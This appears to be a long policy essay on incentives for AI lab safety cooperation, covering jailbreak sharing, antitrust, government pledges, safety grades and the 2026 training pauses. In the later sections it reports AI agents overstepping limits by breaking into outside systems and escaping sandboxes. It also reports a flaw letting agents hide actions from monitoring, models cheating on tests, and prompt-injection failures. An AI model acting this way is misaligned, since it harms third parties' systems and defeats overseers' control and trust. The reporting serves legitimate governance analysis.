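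Sharing also lets a lab influence common standards. The draft scale in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Each factor gets a score from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. With a common scale, labs could agree on which jailbreaks to fix first. A lab that helps write the scale can also make sure it suits how its own teams work.

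Public credit is another benefit. Managers at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all provided statements praising the new scale. A private warning earns no such publicity, because the recipient knows who sent it but customers and prospective employees don't. Labs that mainly want recognition will therefore tend to prefer joint papers and public frameworks to warnings.

The main risks are that a rival will use the information to improve its own product or to make the lab look careless. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote an essay citing OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as evidence that the industry's safeguards were inadequate, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He may well have been right, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company. But a lab whose accident affected only its own systems might see such criticism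 as a reason not to disclose it.

These risks differ between the three kinds of information in the agreement. Warning others about a thief carries almost no risk for a lab. Reporting a jailbreak may be embarrassing, but the lab can fix the flaw first. News that an unreleased model has gained a dangerous ability is more sensitive, because rivals learn from it how far ahead the lab is and perhaps how it got there. It is also the warning other labs most need if they are about to train a similar model. The Forum says members have shared the information covered by the agreement, but its update gives examples only of vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and protocols, and none of a lab revealing a new capability.

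### Members who share but didn't pay

Amazon and Meta come close to being the second-order free riders of the reward-fund models. Both signed the information-sharing agreement, but the Forum doesn't list either as a supporter of the AI Safety Fund. Calling them free riders may be unfair, though, because they joined the Forum seven months after the fund launched, they pay membership fees, and outsiders don't know whether the founders ever asked them to contribute.

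Even if they are, the fund is unlikely to produce the cycle in the models, because the grants go to independent researchers. Labs get the resulting tests whether or not they paid or shared anything. A lab that reports jailbreaks therefore loses no reward when the fund runs low, and has no new reason to stop reporting them. The labs expanded their sharing arrangements while the fund was spending most of its money.

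The fund could still fail to be renewed if members leave each other to pay for it, a problem called second-order free riding, though a few willing payers might be enough to keep it going. The average grant was about $400,000. If each grant produced a test that saved each of the six members $200,000, three members could split the cost and still save more than they paid, even if the other three contributed nothing.

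| Members who split the cost | Each payer's cost | Each payer's net gain | Each non-payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Three | $133,000 | $67,000 | $200,000 |
| Two | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| One | $400,000 | −$200,000 | $200,000 |

If four members are paying, one can stop and be $100,000 better off, as long as the other three continue. If three are paying, each has a reason to continue if it expects the other two to stop when it does. The fund could therefore survive with half the members paying, even though the other half would be better off. The savings in this example are invented, and a lab's managers might see a test that made their model look dangerous as a net loss.

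The private information-sharing channel resembles a reward fund more closely than the AI Safety Fund does, because members contribute knowledge and only members can use it. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary and its announcement sets no minimum, so a member could collect everyone else's warnings without sending any of its own. Outsiders couldn't tell, but the other members probably could, and they would have to decide whether to cut that member off. They might be as reluctant to do so as the players in the lake game.

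The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier labs. This would protect more people, because a jailbreak is dangerous in any powerful model. But it would also weaken the incentive to join, pay fees and meet the membership criteria, unless outsiders had to offer something in return.

### When rivals may legally cooperate

American competition law can discourage labs from cooperating on safety even where it would probably allow them to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves, even if the parties had good intentions.

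Felstead thinks that joint testing, incident sharing and joint development of models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious concerns. Exchanges that reveal prices or release dates are riskier. This is a problem when labs test each other's unreleased models, because access to a model may let a competitor work out when it will launch.

An agreement to pause carries much more legal risk, because stopping development restricts output. Felstead examines four versions of Alaga and Schuett's proposal that labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

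| Arrangement | Legal risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High, because a court may see a plain restriction of output |
| Each lab promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
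| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

The same reasoning applies to the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably require the rival's consent, and a court might then see the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

Felstead proposes several remedies, including having Congress expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already applies the rule of reason to joint research under a contract. Companies that notify the government of such a project can limit damages to the actual harm instead of triple that amount, so a $300 million judgment would become $100 million. The act does not cover restrictions on output, but Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time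 limit and are open to review.

Congress could also exempt the exchange of information about frontier risks from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to do this. Even without new legislation, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the partners together had no more than 20 percent of the market. That would be little use to the leading labs, so Felstead suggests a safe harbour specifically for AI safety research.

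Labs can already ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a planned collaboration, but the Department may decline to answer, and a favourable answer reflects only its current intentions. Official guidance also doesn't prevent customers from suing. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. The case may fail, and it isn't about the Forum's exchange of warnings, but it gives lawyers at every lab another reason for caution.

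AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. The French developer Mistral has made a similar accusation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he also cited a 2014 policy on cyber threats, under which sharing technical information is unlikely to cause legal trouble if the exchange is properly designed. That policy is a good model for sharing jailbreaks but doesn't settle whether labs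 may agree on how fast to develop AI.

The labs could take up Woodward's offer by asking for a review of a narrow plan, such as testing each other's models a month before release. A favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits, but it would remove one of the labs' better reasons for testing only public models. If they still refused to let each other test unreleased models, the more likely reason would be commercial rivalry.

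## Pledges to governments and public safety grades

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are accountable mainly to each other. Most of them have also made promises to governments, at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026. None of these pledges came with money, compute or legal protection. Companies that signed got public credit and perhaps a better chance of avoiding stricter rules.

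### Three promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments. Eight more companies followed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing safety information, protecting model weights, paying outsiders who report flaws and labelling AI-generated audio and images.

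The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 arguably had no obligations under it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own current best.

At Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The policies were due at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The UK government last added signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before that deadline.

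The third pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. Its clause on models that hack other systems followed reports of such incidents by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

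| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies, then 4 more | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) |
| Duties | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | Publish and follow a policy on severe risks | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee |
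| Deadline | None; the promises last until regulations cover the same issues | February 2025 | None at signing |
| Who checks | Nobody | Outside groups, unofficially | An auditor that works with each company |
| What a signatory gains | Public credit | Public credit | Public credit and continued self-regulation |

Companies benefit from freedom from regulation whether or not they sign a pledge. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will continue to let major AI developers regulate themselves. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026, and they benefit from the absence of new rules as much as the six companies that accepted the Accord's duties. It isn't clear whether anyone asked Amazon and Microsoft to sign in 2026.

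Only companies that sign get public credit, so each has its own reason to take part. The day after the Accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the labs' technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As with OpenAI's compute pledge, the companies got this benefit before they had to do anything.

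### What the signatories of 2023 could show

Wang and colleagues checked what the sixteen White House signatories had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on phrases from the original text. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only information the company had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

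| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 percent. (The study's text gives Adobe 37 percent, but its averages and the order of its list both imply 50.)

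Scores varied even more between types of promise.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 100% |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |

The companies did best where they had a commercial reason to act or little to do. Every company described its models' abilities, which is also how it sells them. Companies that didn't make audio or images automatically got full marks for labelling them. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

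The low score for protecting model weights is harder to interpret. Eleven companies got zero, but this means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. A company might have excellent security and prefer not to publish details that could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments included publishing information, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score badly.

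The study also can't show that the pledge changed anything, because it scored the companies only once. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were a better fit for the commitments. If so, the White House mostly recruited companies that already did much of what it wanted, and the pledge added little.

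Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other companies 41 percent. Membership was itself the main way to meet an indicator on sharing information about risks, but that indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, a tenth of the gap. The members were also the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and write about it, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum made them safer.

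### A published policy is not a safety budget

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it required a document by a set date. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies that had published one, although xAI's was still a draft. METR later counted twelve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the pledge could have prompted at most nine of the twelve.

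A company can also have a policy that does not meet the terms of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to do at least part of what they promised, including Meta and xAI, which both appear on METR's list. The group warned that companies could be "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. Mistral, another signatory, still had no policy in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

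Even full compliance would be weak evidence of how much a company spends on safety. A few employees could write a thorough policy in several months, but carrying it out might require hundreds of people and a lot of compute. If one company assigned 2 percent of its compute to safety and another assigned 20 percent, both could publish the same policy and receive the same credit on a tracker.

Wang and colleagues' scores have a similar limitation, because a company could get the point for advancing safety research whether its programme was small or large. Only the indicator on trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a company's products, covered whether a team had enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection met it, mainly because their teams had a role before launch and the power to block malicious users. OpenAI had the highest overall score but missed this indicator.

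A tracker of safety spending would need figures that the labs don't publish, and none of the three pledges requires them.

### Grades as a reward

Public grades offer companies recognition for what they have done instead of what they have promised. The best known are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In a summary of that edition, the institute says competition may reward profits over safety, and it hopes to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

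The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators);
- current harms (9);
- safety frameworks (4);
- existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI (4);
- governance and accountability (4);
- information sharing (10).

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Five of the nine replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and could give more weight to the indicators they considered most important. Grades ranged from an A, worth 4 points, to an F, worth none. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

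| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D+ or lower | Below D | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F (0.65) |
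| DeepSeek | Not graded | Below D | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes a magazine article. The July 2025 grades come from Jain (2025), who presented them as the December grades. They don't match the institute's own record for December and appear to belong to the previous edition.

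Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C attracted attention, but the company missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. If five experts graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had each raised one grade by a single step. xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points.

### What companies did after the grades came out

Between the last two editions of the Index, Meta published a more detailed safety framework, ran more internal and external tests of its models, and rose from sixth to fourth place. For the first time since the Index began, xAI didn't answer the survey, and it fell from fourth to seventh, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports.

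Anthropic ranked first in December 2025, withdrew its general promise to pause less than three months later, and ranked first again in July with the same grade. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. Recognition may do little to prevent such declines, because a company that mainly wants to rank first can lower its standards as long as its rivals stay behind it.

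Meta is the company most likely to have improved because of its grades. But its improvement has other possible explanations, and these would apply to almost any company that did better.

First, the Index itself changed. In 2026 the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, both in the domain of current harms. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the study of compute subsidies discussed earlier, also joined the expert panel. These changes could raise or lower a company's grade even if the company changed nothing. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes comparison easier, but even those scores are harder to compare because the experts can choose their own weights.

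A company can also raise its grade by disclosing more, without doing any more safety work. Suppose a lab has tested its models for dangerous abilities for two years and then publishes the results. Its grade goes up, although the only new safety benefit is that others can read about the tests. A lab can also publish only its best results. The institute can't independently verify what companies tell it, and acknowledges that poor transparency and poor safety are hard to tell apart.

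Laws are another possible cause. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Concern about those deadlines would have led a company to take much the same steps as concern about its grade.

The institute could use the two indicators added in 2026 to separate these causes. It could compare how the companies handled incidents and military contracts before July 2026 with how they handle them afterwards. If the grades matter, the newly graded practices should improve more than similar ones that the Index still doesn't grade. The comparison would be stronger for practices that no new law covers.

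So far, the evidence that recognition sustains cooperation among AI companies is weaker than in the Strasbourg experiment with approval points. Unlike the players in that experiment, the public sees mainly what companies choose to show. It's also unclear how many customers or job applicants care about the difference between a C and a C+. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that he blamed the poor grades on a lack of regulation, so he apparently doesn't expect embarrassment to be enough.

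### Visible work and useful work

Some of the indicators take little effort to satisfy. Companies can improve their position in information sharing by signing the Seoul pledge or the European Union's code of practice, or by answering the institute's own survey. This domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, the same as preparation for extreme risks. If xAI raised its information sharing grade from a D to OpenAI's B−, its overall score would rise from 0.65 to about 0.93, which would move it from an F to a D− without any change in how it trains or tests a model.

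Other work, such as human uplift trials, is expensive and could bring bad publicity if a company has to publish an alarming result. These trials compare people who use a model with people who don't, to measure how much it helps them do something dangerous. None of the nine companies ran one on the flagship model that the Index assessed. The trials are only one of the six indicators for risk assessment, so unless the experts give them a lot of extra weight, a company that wants a better grade would do better to write a clearer policy.

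The institute accepts part of this criticism. It says its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture, and that good results on standard safety tests should count only as a minimum. But it tries to look beyond documents. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, not promises to test, and the experts can mark down an empty policy. They gave xAI's framework only a D because nothing in it connected dangerous test results to release decisions. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, even though some publish a lot of research.

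That defence of the experts' judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't address what they can't see. An overall grade can also hide a serious concern. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the panel criticised Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, for its military work. The panel cited a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the system had been used.

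Graders can get around selective disclosure by running their own tests. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 tests of how AI models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. One measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Another test hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Two other Google models did best, failing 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time, while an Nvidia model failed 94.3 percent of the time.

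A company can't improve these results by publishing a better policy, but it can train its models for the tests, as it could under a subsidy that depended on test results. Most of the behaviour tested also matters to paying customers, so companies already have a commercial reason to fix it. The tracker tests finished models, so it doesn't show how a lab handles a dangerous model before release.

### The Accord since September

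An outside auditor with access to a lab could see much of what graders can't, including failed tests and the resources that safety teams receive. This makes outside auditing the most promising of the Accord's four duties. It would be new for some signatories. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind had no formal audit and that xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body.

Little of this had happened by early December. On 4 October, Trump announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines, which were agreed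 when officials met representatives of all six companies on 3 December.

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for those controls and held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

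Outsiders can check some of these steps, such as whether a company has an auditor. The wording leaves some room for delay, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting on time. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still describes the whole agreement as nonbinding. None of the dates is for finishing an audit or publishing its results. Without published results, a careful company would get no more public credit than a careless one that had also hired an auditor.

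The companies also have a lot of freedom in choosing their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method, and leaves the signatories to develop standards at regular meetings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from stricter rules, but the problem is real. California's new law at least requires auditors to show a state agency that they are competent before it recognises them.

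Google DeepMind and xAI would provide the clearest evidence that the Accord had made a difference, since neither had a proper audit when the experts graded them. If both have working auditors by the middle of 2027, there will be a stronger case that the Accord changed what labs do than there is for the White House commitments of 2023, whose first signatories were probably already doing much of what they pledged. A researcher would still need to rule out the new state and European laws as the cause.

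## The training pauses and slowdown pledges of 2026

A lab gives up little by signing a pledge or publishing a policy, but much more by stopping training on its next model, because its rivals can keep going. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed some of their most advanced training, and their leaders called on the industry to slow down. None of the funds or subsidies described so far pays for a pause, so something else must have persuaded the two labs.

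### What stopped, and for how long

During 2026, AI agents at several companies got into outside computer systems without permission. The most serious case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

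About three weeks after that, OpenAI paused again, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the suspension, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September.

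Anthropic's delay followed no incident of this kind. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He described this as a precaution to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause, so it delayed more by choice than to keep an earlier commitment.

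| Lab | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | Its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic will decide in January whether to wait longer |
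| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Still on hold on 30 November |

Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's continued small-scale research will make up for some of the delay, but not all of it.

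Along with the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from its training and inference teams to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Outsiders could in principle check a transfer of this size, so it is better evidence of extra safety work than a new policy document would be.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The pause is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the period absurdly short. He makes the optimistic assumption that AI will take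 six more generations of models to reach dangerous levels of capability after self-improvement takes off. Six waiting periods would then add at most 84 days. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July, 1,386 people who worked at frontier AI companies had urged the US government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh recount.

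Amodei adopted the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated to do things nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

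Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not commit to a particular speed. Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, not halting training.

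OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

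Support for the idea didn't necessarily lead to restraint. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan. Google broke no pledge, since it hadn't promised to stop releasing models, but its releases show that a lab that holds back alone risks having its competitors carry on without it.

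By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should enforce a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation on risk assessments, audits, evaluators and waiting periods. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the two men didn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored the limits.

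### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic kept its promise at least in part. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

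Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also started discussions with Hugging Face.

These terms required some negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Both labs also choose their own reviewers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the original commitment but thinks the labs haven't provided all the access it implied.

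OpenAI's matching pledge is harder to assess. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The findings are a good argument for giving outsiders access, but they came from a pilot review earlier in the year, so they don't show that OpenAI has admitted the kind of permanent team Altman promised in September.

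### Four motives, and little sign of a reward

OpenAI's pauses look most like a response to danger. Both followed escapes by its own AI agents, and it resumed training after repairs. A lab that can't contain a model has good reason to fix the problem before making the model stronger, even if nobody else benefits. In that sense, the pauses were closer to self-protection than to a contribution to a common pool. They still had some value for others, since the agents had been attacking other people's computers.

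Legal exposure may have strengthened this motive. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. A company that had known about an escape and carried on training would be hard to defend. But the evidence for this is circumstantial, and neither lab gave legal risk as its reason. Competition law discourages labs from agreeing to slow down together, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic each acted alone.

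Reputation is a more promising positive incentive. Amodei writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that "almost without fail", those companies become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This would reward safety work and also push rivals to copy it. But he gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the story. thezvi adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which could mislead rival companies about how much recruits care about it.

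Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his September essay. Alberto mentions the view that the essay was marketing for the sale, but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. The training delay is harder to explain as marketing. Amodei announced it 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November, too late to increase the price of those shares. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's company was raising money as well.

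Matching a rival best explains OpenAI's promise on evaluators, which Altman made in reply to Amodei, but it doesn't explain the pauses. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay, and the company says it made its major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. It also says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

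The evaluators' access is therefore the best candidate for something that recognition helped to bring about, although METR had already worked with Anthropic on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. The pledge made that access closer and more continuous. Letting six people into the building is also a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than giving up six weeks of training, so recognition may be enough to motivate the first but not nearly enough to motivate the second.

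### When two firms would choose to slow down

Labs wouldn't need a reward for pacing if it were already in their own interest. Fudenberg and Koh work out exactly when it is, using a model in which two firms risk a shared disaster once either firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

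A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises, and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises. If both firms race side by side, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth rate. Suppose that the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time, jumps to a constant *λ* as soon as capability passes safety. Pacing together is then worth at least as much as racing together if

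*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If *α* − *β* is 0.2, this cutoff is 0.10 when *g* is 0.5 (safety advances half as fast as a racing firm) and 0.04 when *g* is 0.8. A hazard of 0.10 per year means a little under a 10 percent chance of disaster in a year.

Both firms may prefer pacing and still end up racing. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because it falls behind as the rival's capability keeps rising. It sacrifices growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, and racing remains stable unless the hazard exceeds that amount. The next table uses *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3.

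| Speed of safety, *g* | Only racing is stable | Either is stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.25 | Above 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Hazard below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.10 | Above 0.10 |

In the middle column, a lab that slows down is betting that its rival will slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers, in which a firm slightly ahead of its rival keeps to the speed of safety until the rival catches up. If the rival then slows down, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never stops racing, the careful firm earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A firm that is sure its rival will keep racing has no reason to accept even this small loss. Anthropic made a similar bet when it delayed pretraining.

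### Paying for safety research instead of restraint

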